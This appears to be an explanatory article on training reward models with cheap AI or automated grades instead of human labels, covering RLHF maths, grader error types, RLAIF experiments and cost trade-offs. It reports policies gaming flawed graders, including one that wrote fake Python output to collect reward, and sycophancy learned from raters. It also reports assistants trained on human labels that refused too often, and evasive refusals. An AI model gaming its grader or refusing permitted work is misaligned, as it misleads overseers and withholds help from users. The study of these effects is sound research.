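# Training reward models on cheap automated grades instead of human labels

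## What a reward model learns from, and how a proxy grade can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks like summarising an article or giving advice, where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. People compare answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

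*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) puts the cost of a single human preference label at around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the cost of a verdict from a capable language model at less than a cent. This hundredfold difference gives developers an obvious reason to replace human labels with automated verdicts, called proxy grades. Whether the replacement works depends on how often the proxy grades are wrong, and even more on the pattern of their mistakes.

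### From answer pairs to a trained model

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran an early version of the method on GPT-2, and the basic order of steps is still used. The language model in training, known as the policy, generated four answers to each prompt, and hired labellers picked the best one. The researchers fitted a reward model to those picks and then trained the policy by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. They asked labellers for choices because people had trouble giving consistent scores on an absolute scale. The usual format today is a pair of answers, one chosen and one rejected.

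A reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The labels contain only choices, so something has to connect choices to numbers. That is the job of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(first answer preferred) = σ(r_first − r_second), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss small, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

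loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted preference is σ(0.8) = 69% and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the label were reversed, the same scores would give the recorded choice a probability of only 31%, and the loss would be 1.17. The correction to the scores would be more than twice as large, in the opposite direction. A wrong label therefore produces the largest correction when the reward model had ranked the answers correctly and confidently. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4.

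When developers train a policy against a reward model, they usually penalise it for drifting from its starting point. Ziegler and colleagues used the reward r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)), where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives that answer, ρ(y|x) is the same probability under a frozen copy from before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy drifts away. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text that the labellers judged. Far from that text, the scores are unreliable, and the score can keep rising without the answers getting better, which is called overoptimisation.

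A common way to do the reinforcement learning step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's reward, minus the group's average and divided by its standard deviation, determines how strongly training reinforces that answer. If two answers out of eight earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, the two get +1.73 each and the six get −0.58 each. If all eight earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including its mistakes.

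Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Under the KL penalty, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r/β). Solving for r shows that any policy π implies a reward of β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so cancels when two answers are compared. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy to minimise that loss.

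### Where a proxy grade can replace a person

A proxy grade can be the label on a pair used to train a reward model, the label on a pair used in DPO, or the reward itself, with the grader scoring the policy's answers during training.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes published examples of the first two. The best-known early example trained a reward model on AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. Later work used an off-the-shelf language model directly as the reward. This avoids a weakness of reward models, which learn from an early policy's answers and then have to score a later policy's rather different answers. However, the grader has to run on every answer the policy writes.

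Cheap grades can come from language models, code analysers or forum votes. The most flexible grader is the LLM judge, a language model that reads a question and one or more answers and gives a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judges. A top model can still be too expensive to run on every training answer, which is why developers turn to smaller models or simple code analysers, according to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). Forum votes are cheaper still, because readers have already cast them. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, discussed in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), consists of pairs of Reddit replies.

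When a question has a known answer, a rule-based check can compare the policy's final answer with the answer key. Such checks mostly err by rejecting right answers. For example, a program that matches text may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report that LLM judges tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers, but they also list a model grader that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

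### Agreement with people, and its ceiling

The usual test of a proxy grader is its agreement rate, the share of cases in which its verdict matches a person's. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and an LLM judge decided whether responses violated a rubric. The judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% among the annotators themselves.

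These rates have a ceiling well below 100%, because people disagree. Shen and colleagues cite human agreement of 76% on summaries and 73% on general instructions. In the GPT-2 experiments, the researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of their four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%, and with their hired labellers on 38% to 46%.

If 80% of people prefer the first of two answers, two people drawn at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random person 80% of the time, and no judge can do better. A judge that scores 68% on such pairs has reached "human-level agreement", but it is only as reliable as one person drawn at random and a good deal less reliable than a vote among several.

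An agreement rate can also hide what kind of mistakes a grader makes. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro matched the majority of three experts at similar rates, on 75.3% and 73.9% of preferences. But Cohen's κ, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.44 for GPT-5-Thinking and 0.27 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. The judges were also stricter than the experts on individual rubric items. They nearly always agreed when the experts found a failure, but they also failed items that the experts had passed.

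### Random error and systematic error

The simplest kind of mistake is random. *ROPO* (2024) states the standard model, in which each label is swapped with probability e, whatever the answers look like. If a share p of people truly prefer answer A, a recorded vote for A is either a true vote for A that was recorded correctly, with probability p(1 − e), or a vote for the other answer that was swapped, with probability (1 − p)e. The total probability of a recorded vote for A is therefore e + (1 − 2e)p.

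With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, the result is 0.68, so the better answer still wins, but by a smaller margin. In Bradley–Terry terms, the score gap that fits the labels shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, so the reward model becomes less confident but keeps the right order. More data helps. Out of 100 labels, about 68 go to the better answer, give or take 5, and out of 10,000, the worse answer has practically no chance of getting the majority. Few real pairs get more than one label, but a reward model pools what it learns from similar pairs, which has much the same effect. More data stops helping only as e approaches one half, where the labels carry no information.

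Experiments roughly support this. Shen and colleagues flipped labels in four preference datasets and report that accuracy held up until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong, while the predicted preferences moved towards 50%, as the formula implies. Their summary of accuracy is slightly generous, because with 30% of labels flipped, one reward model kept only 79% of its best accuracy, a large loss given that guessing already scores 50% on pairs. Most of the others kept over 90%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on the benchmark RewardBench with a quarter of its training labels randomised, 0.757 with half, and 0.532, close to guessing, with all of them.

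A systematic error depends on some property of the answer, so it recurs on answers that share that property. For example, a grader might score answers as the public would, but add 2 points to any long answer. When the better answer is short and the other is long, the better answer's true advantage of 1.39 becomes a deficit of 0.61, and the grader picks it only 35% of the time. Collecting ten thousand labels would only estimate that 35% more precisely. The table compares this grader with two others, assuming the better answer is the long one in three out of four pairs.

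| Grader | Picks the better answer when it is short | Picks the better answer when it is long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added error | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% of labels flipped at random | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 2-point bonus for length | 35% | 97% | 81% |

The biased grader has the best overall figure, but it is the only one of the three that would train a reward model to rank padded answers above good short ones.

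Real graders have preferences like this. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one surface feature at a time, then compared reward models' and LLM judges' choices with people's. In one sample, a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise grew to about forty words, with "muscular fortification" in place of stronger muscles. The models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The models chose answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with people least on that feature, so a strong preference is not always a mistake.

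Some systematic errors are harmless or easy to correct. A grader that adds half a point to every answer changes no comparison, because the differences between scores stay the same. Zheng and colleagues found that LLM judges tended to prefer whichever answer came first in the prompt. On deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Shuffling the order at random makes this bias close to random error, because position is then unrelated to any property of the answer. Shuffling can't remove a bias toward long or flattering answers, because length and flattery are properties of the answers themselves. Adding more judges also has limited benefit. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading LLM judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes.

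### What the two kinds of error do to a policy

For a reward that is simply 1 for right and 0 for wrong, Gupta and Joshi give a version of the flip formula that treats the two mistakes separately:

expected reward = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × true reward

A grader's false-positive rate (FP) is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate (FN) is the share of right answers it rejects. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected grade is FP + (1 − FP − FN)p. GRPO subtracts the group's average grade, which removes the constant FP term, so the fraction of the signal left is 1 − FP − FN. On a set of mathematics problems, one LLM grader had an FP of 33.6% and an FN of 16.2%, which left about half the signal. A rule-based check with no false positives and an FN of 10.4% left 90%.

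If the errors were random, halving the signal would mostly slow learning. One model in the survey scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Tolerance varies by model, and another collapsed when 30% were flipped.

To test systematic errors, Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on decimal sums, using a checker that was correct except for one deliberate flaw. Randomly flipping a moderate share of the grades delayed learning but left final accuracy about the same. When the checker accepted near misses, learning plateaued because by about step 50 the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, which left little to learn from. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" was far worse. The policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy dropped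 to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean training.

The checker's average error rate did not predict these results. When the researchers halved the near-miss range so that the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the policy ended up worse. An arithmetic checker with planted flaws is very different from an LLM judge reading essays, but the mechanism requires only a flaw that the policy can learn to trigger.

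### Human labels are not free of it

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data is "low-noise and high-bias", where noise is random error and bias is systematic error. This is a reasonable first guess, but human data can still have some bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that when working conditions push many labellers' judgements in the same direction for a long time, averaging does not remove the shift, even if each person labels independently. Their paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a related mathematical argument that if annotators lean towards answers that agree with the user, a reward model can learn that agreement is good in itself.

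In the GPT-2 experiments, for example, a policy trained with 60,000 human labels on summaries mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. The labellers preferred its output to human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the labellers were mainly checking for copying, which is a quick way to tell that a summary is accurate, and admitted that their quality control had failed to catch this.

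## AI labels against human labels, pair for pair: the RLAIF experiments

When Anthropic used human labels to train a harmless assistant, its crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. As a result, the assistant often refused controversial questions and could get stuck refusing for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a language model's judgments. Researchers now call this approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

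### A reward model with two sources of labels

Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. To make an AI label, they had the assistant write two replies to a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour. A separate language model then read the conversation, the replies as options A and B, and one of 16 principles the researchers had written. One principle was to choose the reply that was less harmful and more like what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. The researchers drew a principle at random for each pair, which made the reward model more robust than using the same one every time.

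Each label was the pair of probabilities that the model gave to A and B, such as 70% and 30%. This is called a soft label, whereas a hard label records only the winner. Soft labels gave much better results, probably because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that options the model gave 70% were right about 70% of the time. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, it usually named a winner at the end of its reasoning, so its probabilities were close to 0% or 100% and no longer well calibrated. Policies trained on them gave more extreme replies. The researchers fixed this by clamping these probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

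Limiting the labels would help because it keeps the score gaps small, so the policy has less to gain from exaggerating whatever the labeller liked. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 60% fits best when the two scores differ by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, while a label of 99% fits best when they differ by 4.6.

Bai and colleagues reported that their models could be overtrained. Some replies to harmful prompts became too harsh, and others ended in boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model rejected the idea at length and then assured the questioner of their worth. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory replies and thought this helped, but they judged this by reading samples and did not measure it.

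Crowdworkers judged the policies trained on AI labels more harmless than those trained on human labels, but two features of the comparison weaken this as evidence for AI labels. First, Anthropic had collected the human labels by asking workers only for the more harmless reply, which favoured evasion. For the final test, it told workers to prefer a reply that explained its objections over an equally harmless but evasive one, so the policies trained on human labels were tested against a different standard from the one they had learned. Second, those policies started from a plain pretrained model, whereas the policies trained on AI labels started from a model that had already learned from critiques and revisions of harmful replies.

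### How to make an AI label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran a more direct comparison at Google. They relabelled existing human-labelled pairs with a language model, then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies, and giving harmless replies. The labeller was PaLM 2 Large, and the policies and reward models started from the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

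To compare two summaries, the researchers gave the AI labeller a prompt containing instructions, then the post and the two numbered summaries. The detailed version of the instructions defined coherence, accuracy and coverage. The researchers asked the labeller to explain which summary was better, added its explanation to the prompt, and ended the prompt with "Preferred Summary=". They then took the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to 1.

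The order of the summaries affected these probabilities. When the researchers swapped the order, PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times on 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. Extra-Small did so on 56% of pairs, nearly always choosing the second. To correct for this, they labelled every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

Suppose the labeller gives summary A a 90% chance when A comes first and 30% when it comes second. The average is 60%, so the soft label is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If the labeller's only fault is that it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever summary comes first, it would have given A 66% without that bias. Under that assumption, the average always favours the summary the labeller would prefer without the bias, but with less confidence than it would have had.

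The reward model's loss on a soft label q for answer A is

loss = −q log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) log σ(r_B − r_A)

With q = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. With q = 0.6 and scores of 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, the reward model predicts a 69% preference for A and the loss is 0.69. Training then shrinks the gap between the scores from 0.8 towards 0.41, where the prediction matches the label, whereas a hard label for A would widen the gap.

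### Agreement with people, and the policies that came out

With the best prompt for each task, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human labels on 78.0% of summaries, 69.1% of helpful replies and 72.1% of harmless replies. Lee and colleagues compared the summary result with how often people agreed with each other on the same dataset, which was 73% to 77% of the time. The comparison probably favours the model, because this test included only summaries on which the human labeller was highly confident.

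The labeller's size mattered more than the prompt. Agreement with human labels on summaries fell to 73.8% with PaLM 2 Small and to 62.7% with Extra-Small. Some popular prompting techniques also lowered agreement. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed prompt cut it from 77.4% to 69.8%, and averaging over 16 randomly sampled explanations reduced it too.

The reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices more accurately than those trained on AI labels. Their accuracy was 79.3% versus 74.2% on summaries, 76.0% versus 67.8% on helpfulness, and 72.1% versus 69.7% on harmlessness. From these figures alone, one would expect the human labels to produce better policies.

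People ranked both policies' answers alongside those of the supervised baseline the policies started from, a model trained only to imitate example answers. For harmlessness, people rated each answer separately as harmless or harmful.

| What people judged | Raw result | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI-labelled policy beats baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human-labelled policy beats baseline | 73% | 61% |
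| Summaries: AI-labelled beats human-labelled | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: AI-labelled policy beats baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: human-labelled policy beats baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: AI-labelled beats human-labelled | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers: baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless answers: human-labelled policy | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers: AI-labelled policy | 88% | 91% |

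Lee and colleagues adjusted for length because both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, averaging 164 characters with AI labels and 161 with human labels, compared with 132. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted the winner from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal lengths. The adjustment removed more than half of the advantage over the baseline on summaries. The policies trained on AI and human labels still performed similarly, and none of the raw differences between them on summaries or helpfulness was statistically significant, though the tests could have missed a small difference.

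The reward models' accuracies may have failed to predict this partly because the held-out choices came from the same pool of labellers as the human training labels. A model trained on those labels can learn the labellers' peculiarities, which helps it on the held-out pairs but not with new raters. Another experiment gives a further reason for caution about accuracy. Lee and colleagues used different prompts to make two sets of AI labels, one agreeing with people 76.1% of the time and the other 78.0%. The labels that agreed with people more often produced the less accurate reward model (74.2% compared with 77.9%), but people preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the other policy's 59% of the time, or 55% after the length adjustment.

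The harmlessness result is the only one in which AI labels clearly won, and it is hard to interpret because an assistant that refused every request would have a perfect harmlessness rate. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later trained policies on the same harmlessness dataset with AI feedback, and their replies averaged between 29 and 51 characters, depending on the training method. That is about the length of "I'm sorry, but I can't help you with that". A policy trained on the human labels averaged 115 characters, though it learned from a fixed set of answers, while the AI-feedback policies learned from their own. Lee and colleagues' 88% may therefore include many replies that were harmless mainly because they contained so little.

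The researchers also added AI labels to human ones for summarization, but this brought no improvement over human labels alone. They suggested training on AI labels first and human labels afterwards, but did not test it. Every comparison used the same pairs for both kinds of label, so the experiments don't show which kind would do better on the same budget.

### A smaller labeller, and no reward model

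PaLM 2 Large was much bigger than the policy it helped train, so the gains might have depended on learning from a stronger model. Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with Extra-Small as the labeller. Its labels agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, but people still preferred the new policy to the baseline 68% of the time, or 59% after the length adjustment. The 68% was not significantly different from the 71% achieved with the large labeller (p = 0.07). One would expect this if most of the small labeller's mistakes were random rather than systematic.

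In a further variant, the researchers dropped the reward model. They asked Extra-Small to rate each answer from 1 to 10 and multiplied each possible score by its probability:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

An answer with a 50% chance of a 7 and a 50% chance of an 8 gets 7.5, and this score, rescaled to between −1 and 1, was the reward. People preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, and to those from a policy trained with the same labeller's reward model 60% of the time (56% after the length adjustment). Lee and colleagues suggested that a reward model imitates the labeller imperfectly and becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Having the labeller score answers directly avoids both problems, but it exposes the policy to the labeller's own errors throughout training, a risk that later experiments examined.

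On the helpfulness task, the judge had the same weights as the starting policy. The trained policy still beat the baseline 66% of the time.

### A stronger teacher as the explanation

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) suggested that such gains might arise only because the model had first learned from a weak teacher. Developers of open models at the time usually trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it on preferences from GPT-4, a stronger model.

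To test this, the researchers took a range of base models and trained each on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. They then collected GPT-4's judgments on pairs of answers to the remaining prompts and trained the models on these with DPO. The AI feedback greatly improved nearly all the base models. But training on GPT-4's own answers to all the prompts did as well or better every time. When the first step also used GPT-4's answers, its feedback added little or nothing. Using Claude in place of GPT-4 gave similar results.

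The same model supplied the training preferences and judged the final answers, using the same prompt for both, so the test should have favoured AI feedback. No people judged the answers, which is a drawback.

Sharma and colleagues illustrated a possible cause with a toy problem that had 100 possible answers. The student's answers clustered around the 40th percentile of quality and the teacher's around the 80th. Preference labels on the student's answers helped it favour its best ones, but almost none were as good as the teacher's typical answer. Training the student to imitate the teacher brought it to that level directly. Feedback can overtake imitation if the student sometimes writes answers above the teacher's level.

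This explanation could account for some of Lee and colleagues' gains over their baseline. They trained their summary baseline on summaries written by Reddit users and did not try training it on summaries by PaLM 2 Large. The explanation can't account for the tie between AI and human labels, since both policies started from the same baseline. It also doesn't fit the helpfulness experiment in which the judge and the starting policy were the same model.

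Sharma and colleagues warned against extending their result to human feedback. Detailed answers are hard to write, and a hurried crowdworker may write a poor one but still recognise a good one. For a language model, however, comparing two long answers can cost more than writing one.

The experiments by Lee and colleagues remain the standard evidence that AI labels can match human ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, a review from April 2026, cites the experiments when summarising how close the two are, and limits the claim to tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. Today's AI labellers are far stronger than PaLM 2, but so are the policies whose answers they have to tell apart.

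### An untrained judge against a trained reward model

Lee and colleagues' labeller was not specially trained to judge. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such training helps, using Llama 3.1 8B both as an untrained judge and as the base for trained reward models. On new pairs from the dataset used for training, the reward models' scores were 9% to 36% higher than the judge's, in relative terms. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, the judge scored about 68% and the reward models about 74%. On UltraInteract, a set of mathematics, coding and logic problems, the scores were about 69% and 94%.

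Much of the advantage disappeared on unfamiliar tasks. After training on UltraInteract, the Bradley–Terry reward model did worse than guessing on the reasoning questions in the RewardBench benchmark, while the untrained judge scored 76.6%. The untrained judge was also the most accurate on the other RewardBench questions, with 78.0%.

UltraFeedback's labels are AI-generated ("scaled AI feedback", in the words of the dataset's title), so this was not a comparison of human and AI labels. The same AI grader labelled both the data used to train the reward models and the data used to test them. Their lead on this dataset shows how much a model gains from learning a particular source of labels, but their results on RewardBench show that little of that gain may carry over to other questions.

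Mahan and colleagues got most of both advantages by training the judge itself. They sampled its written reasoning about each pair and used DPO to favour reasoning that led to the recorded label over reasoning that didn't. The judge trained this way on UltraInteract scored 90.2% on new pairs from that dataset and 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning questions.

### Asking for a score or for a choice

Most of these experiments asked the labeller to choose between two answers, as people usually do. The labeller can instead score each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score wins. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that the two methods disagreed in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI.

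In 2025, He and colleagues compared the two methods on Lee and colleagues' three tasks, using ten labelling models and measuring agreement with human labels. Scores matched the human labels more often than choices did in all 28 comparisons they could make. For Llama 3.1 405B, agreement on summaries was 79.3% with scores and 72.8% with choices, and on harmlessness it was 81.6% and 60.3%. For GPT-4 on helpfulness, agreement was nearly the same, at 73.8% with scores and 73.7% with choices.

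The comparison was somewhat unfair to choices because He and colleagues measured accuracy in each order and averaged the two accuracies, whereas Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities before picking a winner. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model picked the better summary 93.8% of the time when it came second and 27.5% when it came first, so its choice must have changed with the order on at least 66% of pairs. Each of those pairs counted as half right, but averaging the probabilities first could have recovered the right answer on many of them. Scores have a different problem. Two summaries can get the same score, which leaves the pair undecided, so the agreement rate depends on how ties are counted.

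Style also seems to sway LLM judges more when they choose between answers than when they score each one separately. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that comparing answers side by side worsened the judges' bias toward wordiness and an authoritative tone. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers that a judge had rejected, making them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when choosing and 9% when scoring. On pairs that followed their instructions equally well, separate scores tied at least 84% of the time, but judges asked to choose declared a tie in at most 7.3% of cases, even though the prompt allowed ties.

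A judge forced to choose between equally good answers may choose at random, which adds noise to the labels, or by style, which adds systematic error. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found many questions on which a judge's scores barely differed but its choice changed from one run to the next.

Scores can fail in the opposite way, by missing real differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge's separate scores tied on 67% of pairs. In the paper's test on 7,000 pairs with GPT-5 as the judge, direct comparison recovered information missing from the scores. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges on descriptions of a simulated spacecraft landing, and comparison beat scoring for both. The stronger judge was better than the weaker one at ranking but worse at scoring, because it gave so many descriptions a 0 or a 9 that half of the pairs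 tied.

Frequent ties can lower a judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge gives both answers the same score in 67% of pairs and scores the better answer higher in 85% of the rest. Counting each tie as half right, its accuracy is 0.33 × 85% + 0.67 × 50% = 62%. A judge that always chooses and is right 70% of the time is more accurate overall, even though it picks the worse answer more often. Which method suits a given dataset therefore depends on how often its answers differ in quality and how much they differ in style.

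Developers can reduce the ties by using Lee and colleagues' probability-weighted score, which can separate two answers that would both get a written score of 7. They can also give the judge a reference answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), this raised the judges' average agreement with human labels from 67.8% to 73.6% for 11 open models, but only from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

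## AI labels against human labels at the same cost

Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of human and AI labels on the same pairs of answers. A developer with a fixed budget needs a different comparison, because the same money buys far more AI labels. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of data at equal spending. The AI-labelled data did at least as well at every budget up to $1,000. However, it contained different answers as well as different labels, so we can't tell from this result which kind of label is better value for money.

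### What the money buys

The study trained three open base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. Each model first learned to imitate the chosen answer from every pair through supervised fine-tuning. It then trained on the full pairs with DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model.

The human pairs came from existing datasets. The main one for helpfulness was HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared assistants' answers under written guidelines, and the one for summaries was TL;DR, from 2020. For the synthetic pairs, a small model called Tulu (8 billion parameters) took on a random persona, wrote a conversation or a Reddit-style post, and produced two candidate answers. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, judged each pair 32 times with the answers in random order, and the answer it picked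 most often became the chosen answer.

Banerjee and colleagues priced a human-labeled pair at $1.30, based on an earlier project that spent at least $60,000 on 39,000 to 45,000 samples of crowdworkers trying to provoke a model into harmful replies. The figure estimates what similar data would cost to commission today; nobody paid that price for these datasets. Any price between $1.00 and $1.60 led to the same conclusions. A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, at commercial rates for running the models.

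| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Judging accounted for nearly all of the cost of the synthetic data. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56, while judging them cost $1,052.67 because Qwen-3-32B voted 32 times on each pair and wrote a justification with each vote. With one vote per pair, each pair would have cost about a twentieth of a cent.

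The other 31 votes probably bought very little. A single vote already matched the majority 92% of the time on helpfulness and 88% on summaries, and votes from one model share most of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that a panel of n judges is worth when their errors have an average correlation of ρ:

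n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the correlation within panels of a single Qwen3 model was between 0.94 and 0.97. At 0.95, 32 votes provide as much information as 32 / (1 + 31 × 0.95) = 1.05 independent votes. Shuffling the order of the answers also cancels some position bias, which this calculation may not capture, but two votes, one in each order, would remove most of the same bias.

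### The cost curves

Banerjee and colleagues had each trained model answer 2,048 held-out prompts. Another LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each answer with the one people had chosen in the original dataset. A model's win rate was the share of these comparisons it won.

On helpfulness, models trained on synthetic data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars. After that, Llama and Qwen levelled off, and Olmo fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. Models trained on HelpSteer3's human labels stayed close to the untrained baseline up to $1,000. At $13,000, they passed the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. There were no HelpSteer3 runs between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data could overtake synthetic data anywhere in that range for Llama and Qwen.

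On summaries, most of the synthetic gain came from the first $100, and human data never matched it. Llama won 59% of comparisons with $13,000 of human pairs and 72% with the best synthetic data. Qwen won 41% before any training, fell to 20% after 230 human pairs, and needed about 6,000 pairs to recover. With 12,000 pairs, costing $15,600, it reached 53%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small amount of fine-tuning damaged a skill Qwen already had, whereas Olmo and Llama started near zero and had little skill to damage.

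The results for small human budgets are hard to interpret because the training settings were the same at every size. With 76 pairs, batches of 16 and two passes over the data, each stage of training makes about ten updates to the model. The same $100 spent on synthetic helpfulness data gives more than 1,200 updates. The human curve may therefore start flat as much because the model had so little training as because the labels contained little information. More passes over the same pairs might have helped, but the model might also have memorised them.

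Olmo's decline may also have a cause that has little to do with labels. As its win rate fell, the share of its helpfulness answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. If those extra 12 answers in every hundred would otherwise have won at the usual rate, and all of them lost, the win rate would drop by about 10 points, compared with the actual drop of 8. Olmo seems to have learned to cut answers short from the synthetic text, though the study shows only that these cut-off answers became more common as the win rate fell.

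For summaries, Qwen did better with a few hundred dollars of synthetic data than with 12,000 human pairs. That money buys roughly 10,000 to 20,000 synthetic pairs, a similar number, so the lower price isn't needed to explain the result. Lee and colleagues had found that AI and human labels tied on the same kind of task when both labellers judged the same summaries, so there is reason to suspect that something other than the labels made the difference here.

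### Splitting the budget

An obvious compromise is to spend some of the money on each kind of data. If a share α of the budget goes to human pairs, the ratio of the two counts is

human pairs / synthetic pairs = α / (1 − α) × (synthetic price / human price)

If a $13,000 budget for helpfulness data is split 90/10 between human and synthetic data, the $11,700 for human data buys 9,000 pairs. The remaining $1,300 buys about 127,000 synthetic pairs, more than the researchers had made, so the combined dataset is 93% synthetic. The counts come close to equal only at a 99/1 split, which buys 9,900 human pairs and 12,700 synthetic ones.

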